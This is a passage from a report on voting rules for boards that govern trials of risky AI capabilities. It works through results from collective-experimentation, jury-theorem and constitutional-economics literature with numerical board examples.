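The three members with a good safe option would like a short trial that ends when the belief falls to 3/5. The other two have almost nothing to lose and would practically never stop. Ending the trial takes four votes, and the three cannot win over either of the other two, so their choice is between an endless trial, worth 8/9 to each of them, and the safe option, worth 1. They block the trial from starting, which takes only two of them.

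All five members would have gained from a short trial. By the formula above, a trial that stopped at 3/5 would be worth about 1.014 to each of the three cautious members and about 0.39 to each of the other two, who otherwise get almost nothing. If the quota were three instead of four, the cautious members could end the trial themselves, so they would agree to start it, and every member would be better off.

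Anesi and Bowen proved these results for committees in general, and several of their assumptions may not fit an AI board. One is that the trial's design is fixed, so a reluctant member can only accept or refuse it. A veto might instead push the developer to offer better precautions. Anesi and Bowen cite work by Hirsch and others in which veto players improve policies in this way.

In the model, a bad capability benefits nobody, so even the keenest member eventually wants to stop. But a developer could keep earning revenue from a capability that harms other people, and so might never agree to stop. A member who expects that harm would then have more reason to refuse a trial.

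Finally, C gains a little if the capability turns out to be good. If a success were worth less than 1 to C, C would lose from any trial, however short, and no promise about how the trial would end could win its vote. The public agency in the opening example may be in this position.

### Protection against costs that others impose

Unanimity has a long-standing defence in economics. In *The Calculus of Consent*, first published in 1962, Buchanan and Tullock (1999) ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. Chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (available online at Econlib), compares two costs.

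External costs are the losses a person suffers from decisions that others make. They fall as the quota rises and disappear under unanimity, because anyone who would lose from a decision can block it. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the quota, and steeply near unanimity. Under a low quota, the other members can replace someone who asks too much for a vote, but under unanimity they need every vote, so each member has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can hold out for most of the gains.

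The best quota minimises the sum of the two costs. If only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide everything, as they note in a later chapter, Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They find nothing special about a simple majority and expect sensible groups to use different quotas for different kinds of decision. They argue that a person should insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that could do them serious damage. Their example is rezoning a plot of land, which may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners. A public agency that has to deal with the damage from AI attacks could make the same argument.

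The example board confirms part of this. C loses 0.026 per unit of time under majority rule and nothing under unanimity. But unanimity avoids that loss by preventing the trial, so the board as a whole loses more than 3.2, and C misses the 0.021 it could have gained from a short trial.

In Anesi and Bowen's model, the trial fails because A cannot commit to ending it. Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs do not explain this loss well. Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that never happen as a cost of deciding, but they attribute them to members who hold out for better terms. In the model, C does not ask for anything extra, and proposals and votes take no time.

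In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. The example contradicts this if payments are impossible, because someone with an equal chance of becoming A, B or C would expect 2.07 under majority rule and only 1 under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this result by allowing compensation, so that a proposal passes the test of unanimity whenever the winners can pay the losers enough to agree. Their case for unanimity is therefore much weaker on a board whose members cannot pay each other.

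It also depends on members not knowing their future roles. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with lasting, predictable coalitions. Members of an AI board know from the start who will sell the capability and who will handle the accidents. On the example board, C would vote for unanimity as the general rule, while A and B would vote for majority.

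*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) raises a more basic objection, that people who decide together seem unable to avoid being vulnerable to one another's authority. For example, unanimity protects C from A and B before a trial starts, but once the trial is under way, the same rule prevents C from ending it without A's permission.

### Rules that nobody can enforce

All of this assumes that members obey the result of a vote. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) drop that assumption, because no outside authority can force a sovereign state to comply. Agreements between AI companies, such as the one behind the planned standards authority, may also lack an outside enforcer.

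In Maggi and Morelli's model, the members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action that works only if all of them take part. Each member privately learns whether its own cost is below or above the benefit, and then they vote. An outvoted member can refuse to cooperate, which saves it a loss today but ends cooperation for good. It complies only if:

k − b ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × U

Here *k* is the loss to a member who opposes the action, *b* is the benefit, and *U* is the average value of one future decision to a member. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next decision relative to the current one. It is higher when members are patient, expect to stay in the organisation, and make decisions often.

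Suppose three companies consider a series of joint safeguards, each of which works only if all three adopt it. A safeguard brings each company a benefit of 1. It costs a company 0.5 if the company favours it and 1.8 if it does not, and each company is equally likely to favour it or not. If two companies are in favour, their combined gain of 1 exceeds the third company's loss of 0.8, so majority rule is best. Under that rule, a decision is worth 0.0875 to each company on average, compared with 0.0625 under unanimity. But an outvoted company can avoid its loss of 0.8 by refusing to comply, so it will comply only if δ is at least 0.90.

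If δ is lower, unanimity is the best rule that the members will obey, because no one has to act against their own interests. Maggi and Morelli find that requiring a larger majority, as a compromise between the two rules, does not help. It does not reduce what an outvoted member saves by defecting.

Maggi and Morelli's model predicts majority rule in organisations that make many decisions and whose members expect to stay. It predicts the same where members tend to want the same things, because they gain more from future cooperation and so have more to lose by defecting. For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority for the rest. They point to the European Union, which decides most matters by some form of majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

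Maggi and Morelli defend unanimity on different grounds from Buchanan and Tullock. They think that members who do not yet know their roles should almost always prefer a majority rule if someone can enforce it, and fall back on unanimity if nobody can.

Maggi and Morelli's result does not apply directly to a trial, because unanimity works differently in the two models. In Maggi and Morelli's model, nothing happens without everyone's cooperation, and each decision is separate from the one before. In Anesi and Bowen's model, a trial that everyone has approved continues until everyone agrees to end it.

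If the trial on the example board needed the continuing cooperation of all three members, C could end it at a belief of 2/3 by withdrawing, so C would be willing to start. The total payoff would be 4.94, which is less than under majority rule but well above the 3 that the board gets when A can block the ending. A short trial is therefore possible when continuing requires unanimous consent, but not when stopping does.

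Whether C has this power in practice depends on who controls the capability. A cloud provider can withdraw its servers, but a public agency may have nothing that the trial needs. A developer that runs the model on its own machines could also ignore a vote to stop, so without enforcement it could veto ending the trial even if the written rule required only a majority.

Maggi and Morelli assume that members have equal prospects, but they briefly consider the case where some would lose less if the organisation collapsed. Such members are harder to punish for defecting, so Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best rule the members would obey might give a veto only to these powerful members. On an AI board, the developer is probably the member best able to carry on alone. In the example, giving A a veto produces the longest trial, and the lowest payoff for C, of any rule in the table.

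## What changes when members learn who gains and who loses

The members of the example board knew from the start what a success would be worth to them, but in many cases members would find this out only by running the trial. A cloud provider that offers its customers a bug-finding model, for example, would not know beforehand whether it would attract new business or spend a year cleaning up after attackers who used the same model.

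Fernandez and Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that uncertainty about who will gain can lead a majority to reject a reform that a majority would certainly keep once it was in force. Suppose everyone on a board of five companies knows that a capability will make three of them gain 3 each and the other two lose 2 each. Two companies already know that they will gain. The other three know only that one of them will, so each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 and a two-in-three chance of losing 2, an expected loss of 1/3. All three vote no, and the proposal fails by three votes to two. If the board had gone ahead, the third winner would have learned that it gained and joined the first two in voting to keep the capability, again by three votes to two. By rejecting the proposal, the companies together forgo a net gain of 5.

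Promising a second vote after a trial does not help, because the three unsure companies can foresee the result. The opposite mistake, adopting a capability that hurts the majority, is easier to correct because the majority can vote to stop once it learns that it loses.

### Sure winners and unsure members

In Fernandez and Rodrik's setting, everyone learns at once who has gained, but in Strulovici's model, winners emerge one at a time and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The board has an odd number of members, *N*, who begin with the same belief α that the capability is good for them. Whether it is good for one member is independent of whether it is good for another. Successes again arrive at a rate of γ and are worth *r*, but only members for whom the capability is good receive them. A member's first success makes them a sure winner, and the whole board sees it. Members without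 a success remain unsure and grow more pessimistic.

The members vote continuously on whether to try the capability or take the safe option. Unlike in Anesi and Bowen's model, a trial continues only while enough members vote for it. The quota is the number of votes needed to continue, so under unanimity any member can end the trial.

Once sure winners hold a majority, they keep the capability for good. Strulovici works backwards from that point. Suppose the winners are one short of a majority, and let *m* be the number of other unsure members. An unsure member wants to stop at the belief α that solves:

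αγr + αγ(γr − s)/ρ + mαγ(αγr − s)/ρ = s

A single decision-maker would weigh only the first two terms. The third accounts for the chance that another member succeeds first. That would complete the winners' majority, and this member would then have to accept the capability whether or not it ever benefits. When the member's belief is below the break-even level, the third term is negative, so the member gives up sooner than it would alone.

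On a board of three members who all have B's payoffs from the example board (2 for a success and 1 from the safe option), each member would stop at a belief of 1/3 if it decided alone. If one member has had a success and the other two have not, both unsure members vote to stop at a belief of 0.366. At that belief, an unsure member expects 0.73 from the capability today. The chance of becoming a winner adds 0.37, and the chance that the other unsure member wins first subtracts 0.10. The total is 1, the same as the safe option.

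Solving Strulovici's equations for the remaining cases gives the beliefs at which this board would end a trial.

| Sure winners so far | Majority | Unanimity | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| One | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Two | Never stops | 0.33 | Never stops |

Under majority rule the threshold falls with each new winner, so good news for one member makes the others more willing to continue, even though it also brings closer the day when the winners can outvote the rest. An unsure member whose belief is below break-even continues only because it hopes to become a winner itself. If the board stopped as soon as one member succeeded, that member would lose the capability just as it learned that the capability was good for it, so unsure members would have nothing to hope for.

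The winner who completes the majority is an exception. At a belief of 0.42, the first success on the board of three raises the two unsure members' prospects from 1 to 1.02 per unit of time. If one of them then succeeds, the last member's prospects drop to 0.84, because that member can no longer stop the trial.

### The loser trap and winner frustration

Strulovici names two risks that members face only because they share control. The loser trap is the risk that winners gain enough votes to make the capability permanent for members who do not benefit from it. Winner frustration is the risk that unsure members end a trial that has already proved good for another member. A single decision-maker faces neither risk, because it can keep the capability if it benefits and drop it if it does not. Both risks make a trial less attractive to a member who does not yet know whether it will benefit.

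A majority of unsure members also ignores what the winners would lose. On the board of three, with one sure winner, the majority stops the trial when the unsure members' belief falls to 0.37. The three members could then together expect 3.53 per unit of time from continuing under the plan that maximises their total payoff, compared with 3 from the safe option. If all three began with a belief of 0.75, the majority would wait 1.65 units of time for a second winner, while the best plan would wait 2.82. Strulovici proves that the majority's stopping point in this model is never below the best plan's, so the majority may end a trial too early but not too late.

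Faster learning does not solve the problem. If successes came almost at once, a single decision-maker would test a capability at nearly any belief, because it would lose almost nothing by finding out. But on a board of five with these payoffs and two sure winners, the three unsure members would stop at a belief of 0.25, however fast they could learn. On a board of 101 with 50 sure winners, the unsure members would stop at 0.49, just below the break-even belief of 0.5. In a very large group, each member has so little influence over later votes that it behaves as if it could learn nothing from the trial. The pattern is less regular among small groups, because adding members also adds potential winners, which can reduce winner frustration.

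Unanimity removes the loser trap, since no member has to accept the capability against its will. It also increases winner frustration, because a winner can keep the capability in the long run only if every other member turns out to be a winner too. On the board of three, two sure winners would together receive 4 per unit of time from the capability, more than the 3 that the whole board gets from the safe option. The last member would still end the trial once its belief fell to 1/3. All three members can foresee this, so under unanimity they start a trial only if their belief is at least 0.45, compared with 0.42 under majority.

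At the other extreme, a board could let a single yes vote keep the trial going. Winners would then not risk having the trial stopped against their wishes, but any one of them could force the losers to continue it. Strulovici shows that no fixed quota is best for all boards, because for any two quotas, either can do better, depending on the payoffs and starting beliefs.

### When a trial has negative value

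A single decision-maker is never worse off for having the chance to learn, because it can ignore what it finds out. A board member can be, because the other members may act on what they learn. Strulovici gives an extreme example with ten members, in which the capability is worth 3 to a winner and 0 to a loser, and the safe option is worth 1. Trying the capability reveals immediately who wins, and then one member, drawn at random, decides for everyone. That member is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and the other nine are always the opposite.

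Each member has an even chance of being a winner, so using the capability without any further decision would be worth 1.5 on average. But the decision-maker stops if the nine win and continues if they lose. Each member's expected payoff before the draw is therefore 0.65, so the whole board prefers the safe option.

Something similar can happen under ordinary majority rule when a trial produces both successes and incidents. Suppose three members are unsure whether they will gain or lose, and one suffers an incident that shows it is a loser. It will vote no from then on, so the trial can continue only if both of the others want it to. They can safely go on because neither can force the capability on the other. If the first member has a success instead, a success for either of the others would leave the third stuck with the capability, so both become more cautious. The board therefore tends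 to continue after a member has been harmed and to stop after a member has gained. As a result, the capability is most likely to last, for each member, when that member has lost.

In Strulovici's numerical example, a capability gives a winner 0.1 per unit of time and a loser −1, while the safe option gives 0. The capability breaks even when the probability of being a winner is 0.9091. A single decision-maker would continue until that probability fell to 0.9001, but a board of three stops at 0.9095, when the capability still has a higher expected payoff than the safe option. This early stopping requires a severe loser trap and slow learning, and the effect is tiny here even though a loser loses ten times what a winner gains. Strulovici also proves that it cannot occur if continuing requires unanimity. This is an argument for giving members a veto, regardless of how much any one of them would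 lose.

### When the news is bad

Strulovici also analyses trials in which the only evidence comes from incidents. Each member receives a constant benefit if the capability is good for that member and suffers incidents at random if it is bad for that member. A member's first incident shows that it is a sure loser. As with a single decision-maker, the trial can stop only when an incident reveals a new loser.

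In these conditions the board may use the capability for too long. Suppose members for whom it is safe gain 1 per unit of time and members for whom it is unsafe lose 3. Once one of three members has suffered an incident and the other two are almost certain that they are safe, those two will vote to continue, although the board as a whole loses 1 per unit of time. Two companies that have had no incidents could outvote a public agency in this way.

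The board may also refuse a trial that it should have started. At the outset, no member knows whether it will suffer the first incident, and the one that does would learn that it was a loser just as it joined the minority. A planner who cared about the total payoff would always accept a quick and complete test of who gains and who loses, but the members may prefer never to find out. Strulovici expects the fear of being trapped in the minority to matter most at the beginning, and the neglect of losers to matter more as their number rises.

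His result that winners encourage the others has no exact counterpart here. A new loser can make the unsure members more willing to go on, because the loser adds a vote against a capability they may later want to stop. Khromenkova (2017) also extends the model to bad news in the unpublished paper *Collective experimentation with breakdowns and breakthroughs*, as Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) note in *Collective Experimentation*.

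### A quota that rises over time

When the evidence comes from successes, a board can correct the majority's mistakes by raising the quota on a schedule fixed before the trial. If a capability is good for most members, the number of winners should grow over time. The board can therefore let a few winners keep the trial going early on and require more of them later. Strulovici proves that some schedule of this kind always produces the highest total payoff. The schedule depends only on the date, so nobody has to count winners or judge evidence to apply it.

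On the board of three, with a starting belief of 0.75, the best plan ends the trial after 1.57 units of time if nobody has won and after 2.82 if exactly one member has. The board can achieve this by requiring one yes vote to continue before time 2.82 and two from then on. As long as nobody has won, the three members have identical interests, and they will all choose to stop at 1.57. If one has won, that member's vote alone keeps the trial going until 2.82, when the other two can end it. If two have won by then, their votes are enough to keep the capability permanently.

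Members who have the same prospects at the start would all vote for this schedule, because the plan with the highest total payoff also gives each of them the highest expected payoff. But not all of them would keep to it willingly after learning more, so the schedule has to remain binding. Strulovici considers a board that instead decides at each vote how long to continue and what quota to use next time. If unsure members control such a vote, they choose what suits them and disregard the existing winners, so the board can again miss the best outcome.

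A board might instead commit to the capability for a fixed term and hold no votes until the term ends. A long term takes away the board's ability to respond to evidence, which was the reason for holding a trial. Members would accept a permanent commitment only if their belief exceeded the break-even belief.

The schedule is harder for AI boards to use for three reasons. The right dates depend on the success rate and the starting belief, and a board may know neither. Members also rarely have the same prospects, so they would disagree about the schedule from the start. Finally, winners may become more powerful as they profit from the capability. Strulovici points out that this would push the effective quota down over time, although it should rise, and that members who foresaw this would be even more reluctant to start.

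Members might also conceal whether they have gained, since companies treat such information as confidential. In Strulovici's basic model this causes no trouble, because the votes reveal how many winners there are. Each time the belief reaches a threshold, winners vote to continue and unsure members vote to stop. Winners want to be counted because that prolongs the trial. An unsure member could also prolong the trial by posing as a winner, but others might win in the meantime and keep the trial going after that member wanted to stop.

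The assumption that members' luck is independent suits commercial benefits better than security flaws, which tend to affect everyone who uses the same model. Strulovici finds that if a capability tends to be good or bad for all members together, the loser trap and winner frustration both shrink and members learn faster, so they are more willing to experiment. Opposed interests can make members more or less willing. If two members of a board of three always gain or lose together and the third always does the reverse, the pair controls every vote and need not fear a trap. Chen's *Collective Experimentation with Correlated Payoffs* extends the model so that a member's own results are also evidence of how good the capability is overall.

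### A laboratory test with and without an intermediate vote

Freer and colleagues turned Strulovici's problem into a game with three members and three votes. The members first decide whether to start a risky project. If they do, each may receive a favourable signal, which proves that the project is good for that member. They then vote on whether to continue, receive a second round of signals, and vote on whether to adopt the project permanently. Everyone sees all the signals.

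Each player had a 50% chance of benefiting from the project. In each round, a player who would benefit had a 50% chance of receiving a favourable signal, and other players never received one. Adopting the project paid 500 tokens to a player who benefited and 50 to one who did not, while the safe option paid everyone 350. A player without a favourable signal had a 1/3 chance of benefiting after one round and a 1/5 chance after two. After two rounds without a signal, the project was worth an average of 140 tokens to that player, compared with 350 from the safe option. Adopting the project gave the three players the highest expected total if at least two of them had received favourable signals.

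In theory, a majority should always stop after the first round if exactly one player has a favourable signal. If the project continues, each of the other two players has a 1/6 chance of receiving a favourable signal and so gaining 150 tokens over the safe option. But there is also a 5/36 chance that only the other player receives one, in which case the player without a signal is outvoted and ends up 210 tokens worse off on average. Continuing therefore has an expected loss of about 4 tokens for each of them. If nobody has a favourable signal after the first round, the project can go through only if two players receive one in the second. An unsure player is then much less likely to end up in the minority and should vote to continue. A first winner therefore makes the others more cautious in this short game, the reverse of what happens in Strulovici's continuous model.

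Freer and colleagues compared repeated majority voting with a rule that dropped the intermediate vote. Dropping that vote is optimal in theory because it prevents two unsure players from stopping too early. The researchers note that the board could achieve the same by requiring unanimity to abandon the project at the intermediate stage. One yes vote would then keep the project going at that stage, and two would be needed at the end, which is the simplest form of a rising quota.

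The subjects were 96 undergraduates at George Mason University, half of them under each rule. They played 15 rounds in groups of three, which the experimenters reshuffled after every round. Nearly all groups started the project. At the intermediate vote, groups with no favourable signal stopped 41% of the time, groups with one stopped 33% of the time, and groups with two or three stopped 11% of the time. The difference between 41% and 33% was not statistically significant. Theory predicted that groups with one favourable signal would always stop and that the others never would.

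The rates at which groups finally adopted the project were as follows.

| Players with favourable signals | Repeated majority, all groups | Repeated majority, groups that reached the final vote | No intermediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 13% | 12% |
| One | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| Two or three | 75% | 91% | 94% |

Groups that reached the final vote behaved much the same under either rule. Under both, they adopted the project more than a third of the time when only one player was sure to benefit. Players without a favourable signal cast about a quarter of their votes at that stage for the project. Freer and colleagues call this over-optimism.

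The intermediate vote helped by stopping some projects before the players could adopt them by mistake. We can roughly estimate the effect by combining the adoption rates with the payoffs and the theoretical chance of each set of signals. Without the intermediate vote, a group gained about 45 tokens on average from projects it was right to adopt and lost about 61 from those it was wrong to adopt. With the vote, it gained about 35 and lost about 39. Stopping early therefore gave up some good projects, worth about 10 tokens, but avoided about 22 tokens of losses.

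Freer and colleagues' own estimates, which also correct for chance, put the average result 3 tokens below the safe option under repeated majority and 14 below it without the intermediate vote. The students would therefore have done better under either rule by never starting. If all players had voted as theory predicts, the ranking would have been reversed, with results about 32 tokens above the safe option under repeated majority and 47 above it without the intermediate vote. The students improved with practice, and in the last five rounds the average result was 8 tokens above the safe option under repeated majority but still about 1 token below it under the other rule.

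To separate over-optimism from plain error, Freer and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which players sometimes vote at random and sometimes vote yes regardless of their signals. They estimated that players voted at random 21% of the time under repeated majority and 25% under the rule without an intermediate vote. Among the remaining votes, they estimated over-optimism at 36% under repeated majority and 5% under the other rule. The gap comes from the intermediate vote, because leaving it out lowered the estimate for repeated majority to 7%. In their simulations, the rule without the intermediate vote is better only if players make few mistakes. Even with no over-optimism, players must vote carefully at least 80% of the time, and if over-optimism reaches 15%, repeated majority is better however careful the other votes are.

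Risk aversion does not explain the pattern, since cautious players would have preferred the safe 350 tokens. Players who disliked unequal payoffs would also have wanted to stop. Players who cared about the group's total earnings would have voted against the project when only one player was sure to benefit, but many players did not.

The intermediate votes are weaker evidence of over-optimism than the final ones. Only about 4 tokens (21 cents) were at stake, so a player had little reason to work out the right vote. Freer and colleagues also find that if players can expect mistakes at the final vote, an unsure player should vote to stop at the intermediate stage whatever signals the others have. The groups that stopped with no favourable signal were therefore wrong by the original theory, but they may have been right to expect mistakes from their fellow players.

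The experiment supports keeping a vote in the middle of an AI board's trials, at least if the members tend to hope for the best. Freer and colleagues tested only a rule that removed the vote altogether, so their results are not evidence against every rising quota. They also caution that one person's mistake matters less in a larger group.

### Voting in continuous time

In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, a Purdue University dissertation, Hudja tested Strulovici's model in its original form, with voters who could stop the trial at any moment. In cases where both groups and people deciding alone should eventually have wanted to stop, the groups stopped earlier than the individuals and earlier than the plan with the highest total payoff called for. The groups also waited longer as more winners appeared, which supports Strulovici's prediction of falling thresholds.

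Both groups and individuals stopped earlier than the model predicts. In a separate experiment with people who decided alone, Hudja found the same early stopping and traced part of it to risk aversion. In the voting experiment, further treatments made both risk aversion and mistakes in updating beliefs unlikely explanations.

Hudja's subjects abandoned the risky option too soon, whereas Freer and colleagues' students adopted it too often. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Hudja's subjects chose when to stop waiting for a success, while most of the costly mistakes in the other experiment came at a final vote, after which there was nothing more to learn. In both experiments, groups were more likely to continue when more members had won, although the evidence from the three-vote game is weaker. No replication of either experiment is known, and neither included incidents, which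 an AI safety board would probably see more often than any other kind of evidence.

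## What changes when members hold different safety evidence

This report has so far assumed that all members see the same evidence. On a real board, a developer knows what its own testers found, a cloud provider sees how customers misuse a model, and a public agency may have intelligence about attackers. Members who want the same outcome can therefore disagree, and the voting rule affects how much of their private evidence influences the decision.

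### How a majority vote pools private tests

Suppose five board members all want to deploy a capability if it is good and refuse it if it is dangerous. Before any testing, the capability is equally likely to be good or dangerous, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each member runs a private test that is correct 70% of the time, independently of the other tests.

A member who decided alone would be wrong 30% of the time. If everyone votes according to their own test, a majority is wrong only when at least three of the five tests are:

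10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

With 21 members, the figure falls to 2.6%. This follows from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Members don't have to disclose their test reports, because their votes reflect what the reports show.

The result depends on the tests being independent. If all five members ran the same public benchmark, they would all get the same answer and be wrong 30% of the time, and adding more members would not help. An outsider may also have captured the members, for example a developer that supplied all their test data. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous, so a unanimous verdict can deserve less trust than a divided one.

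A small risk of capture is enough to produce this effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five members would vote yes whatever the truth. A 4–1 vote in favour can then come only from an honest board, and after such a vote the capability is 93% likely to be good. After a 5–0 vote, which could come from a captured board, it is only 80% likely to be good.

### Why a member may vote against its own evidence

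If the same five members must agree unanimously to deploy, and each still follows its own test, they deploy a dangerous capability only 0.2% of the time. They also refuse a good one 83% of the time, because one misleading test is enough to block it.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that careful voters would not behave this way. A member's vote changes the result only if the other four all vote yes. If those four are following their tests, then all four tests were favourable. Even if the member's own test was unfavourable, the capability is then 93% likely to be good, so the member should ignore its own test and vote yes.

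Not everyone can reason like this, though, because if all members ignored their tests, a yes vote would mean nothing. In equilibrium, members with favourable tests always vote yes, and those with unfavourable tests vote yes with some probability *x*. A good capability then gets each member's vote with probability 0.7 + 0.3*x*, and a dangerous one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*x*. A member with an unfavourable test must be indifferent between its two options when the other four have voted yes:

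(3/7) × [(0.7 + 0.3x)/(0.3 + 0.7x)]⁴ = 1

The solution is *x* = 0.58. The board now deploys a dangerous capability 18% of the time and refuses a good one 49% of the time. Under majority voting, each mistake happens 16% of the time. A board that adopts unanimity for safety could therefore deploy dangerous capabilities more often than it would under majority rule.

Under unanimity, a board of 21 members deploys a dangerous capability 22% of the time and refuses a good one 47% of the time. Adding more members never makes both errors rare.

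Feddersen and Pesendorfer wrote about juries that need unanimity to convict. For an AI board that needs unanimity to deploy, deploying a dangerous capability corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. If the board instead needs unanimity to end a trial already running, stopping the trial corresponds to conviction. With the same numbers, the board would then stop a good trial 18% of the time and let a dangerous one continue 49% of the time.

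Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials to the model of jury voting: communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Under certain conditions, jurors then vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

Suppose the board must be unanimous either to deploy or to refuse, and a split vote is a mistrial, after which the board runs five new tests and votes again. If the other four members vote yes, a member with an unfavourable test can now vote no without causing a final refusal. Deploying at once would be right 93% of the time, compared with 98.6% if the board waited for five tests to agree, so the member should vote no if the drawbacks of repeating the tests are small.

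Much of this accuracy comes from the extra testing. The board would need nearly six rounds on average, or about 29 tests. A single majority vote on 29 independent tests would be wrong 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% under the repeated unanimous vote. The comparison also assumes that each round of tests provides new evidence. An AI board that reran the same evaluations after a deadlock would learn very little.

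### Jury experiments and the effect of discussion

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave each subject private information about which of two states was true, one representing guilt and the other innocence. They compared groups of three and six, majority and unanimity rules, and votes with and without prior deliberation.

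In an experiment on jury voting, a large fraction of subjects under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. If each private signal is right 70% of the time, and convicting the innocent is as bad as acquitting the guilty, the theory predicts that 31% of such subjects will do this in a group of three and 65% in a group of six. Individual votes supported the theory, but the groups' decisions did not always match its predictions.

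Under unanimity, fairly accurate predictions of how individuals vote can still give poor predictions of the group's error rates, because every member has to vote yes. Suppose that, on the board of five, members with favourable tests mistakenly vote no 10% of the time, while the others vote as the theory predicts. The board then refuses a good capability 66% of the time instead of 49%, and deploys a dangerous one 14% of the time instead of 18%.

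Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicted. Discussion before the vote made those differences much smaller and improved outcomes in every treatment.

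It makes sense that discussion helped groups whose members had the same goal. Once members have shared all five test results, they all draw the same conclusion, and any quota gives the same decision. More surprisingly, discussion also helped groups with conflicting interests. For an AI board, requiring members to disclose their test results before voting may therefore matter more than the choice between majority and unanimity.

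The experiments leave out some reasons companies keep test results to themselves. A detailed report of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker or a competitor, and a developer may not want its regulator to see it. If sharing takes time or money, members may stop sharing once they have enough votes to pass a proposal. The voting rule then matters again, because it determines how many members they need to persuade.

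Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as finding that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought", even though nobody can be outvoted. On an AI board, a developer who knows that one worried member can block a deployment has a strong reason to withhold an unfavourable test result.

### Separating a veto from a no vote

Under unanimity, a single no vote blocks a deployment, whatever the reason for it. A member may vote no because its own test was mildly unfavourable, a result the board should weigh against the other tests. Or it may know that the deployment would harm it whatever the others have found, perhaps because it has private knowledge of how much its own safety would suffer.

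Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose giving each member both an ordinary vote and a veto. A proposal passes if it wins a majority and nobody uses a veto. A member with weak evidence against the proposal can vote no and let the majority decide, while a member who would lose from it can still block it.

They prove that majority rules with veto power are Pareto superior to the usual forms of unanimity, so no member is worse off and some are better off. In a broad class of situations, these rules are also ex ante efficient, which means that before members receive their private evidence, no other rule could raise one member's expected payoff without lowering another's. An earlier version, *Get Rid of Unanimity*, describes a group that wants to change the status quo only if the change harms none of its members. For such a group, the veto rule largely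 combines majority rule's ability to pool information with unanimity's ability to protect minorities.

Suppose no member of the board of five has a private reason to object. Under unanimity, the board deploys a dangerous capability 18% of the time and refuses a good one 49% of the time. Under majority rule with a veto, both figures are 16%, provided that members with unfavourable tests vote no but do not veto.

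A member who votes no has good reason not to veto as well. The veto would matter only if at least three of the other four members had voted yes. In that case, the capability is 77% likely to be good despite the member's own unfavorable test result, so blocking it would usually be a mistake. A veto therefore shows that the member knows something the other votes could not outweigh.

This restraint fails if the required majority is too low for the harm at stake. If wrongly deploying were more than about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly refusing, a member with an unfavourable test result would want to veto a proposal that needed only three votes, and the veto rule would start to work like unanimity. Requiring four votes keeps the two rules distinct until the ratio reaches about 12.7. A board should therefore set the required majority according to the harm that all members want to avoid, and reserve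 the veto for concerns that this requirement cannot address.

International bodies would be natural candidates for the rule. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) lists NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the bodies that still rely on unanimity or consensus. Bouton and his co-authors expect little resistance to switching to it, since every member would keep the power to block decisions.

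Nobody appears to have tried the rule on an AI board. A member could threaten a veto to extract concessions even if it had no evidence of harm. The rule also applies only to a single decision about whether to change the status quo, so it would not have helped member C in the earlier example, who vetoed a trial because A could prevent the board from ending it.

### When any one party can act alone

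The opposite of unanimity is when one yes is enough. This can happen without a formal rule, for instance when five companies each hold a copy of the same model and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse such cases in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

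In their model, *N* parties all want to act if and only if an initiative has a positive value for everyone. Its true value is *V*, and each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, and no party is biased towards optimism or pessimism. If *F*(*d*) is the probability that an error is below *d*, then one party rejects a harmful initiative with probability *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is:

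P = 1 − F(−V)^N

The party with the most optimistic estimate decides, and more parties make it more likely that someone's estimate will be far too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead is as follows.

| True value | One party decides | Any of five can act | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% |
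| −1 | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 0.01% |

If the initiative's value is −1, each party alone would wrongly go ahead about one time in six, but with five parties the initiative is more likely than not to happen, even though none of them is selfish or reckless.

The same error occurs in reverse when any one party can block. For an initiative worth +1, each of five parties has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and his co-authors call this spoiling and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many of those vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what would benefit everyone. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would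 impede peace talks.

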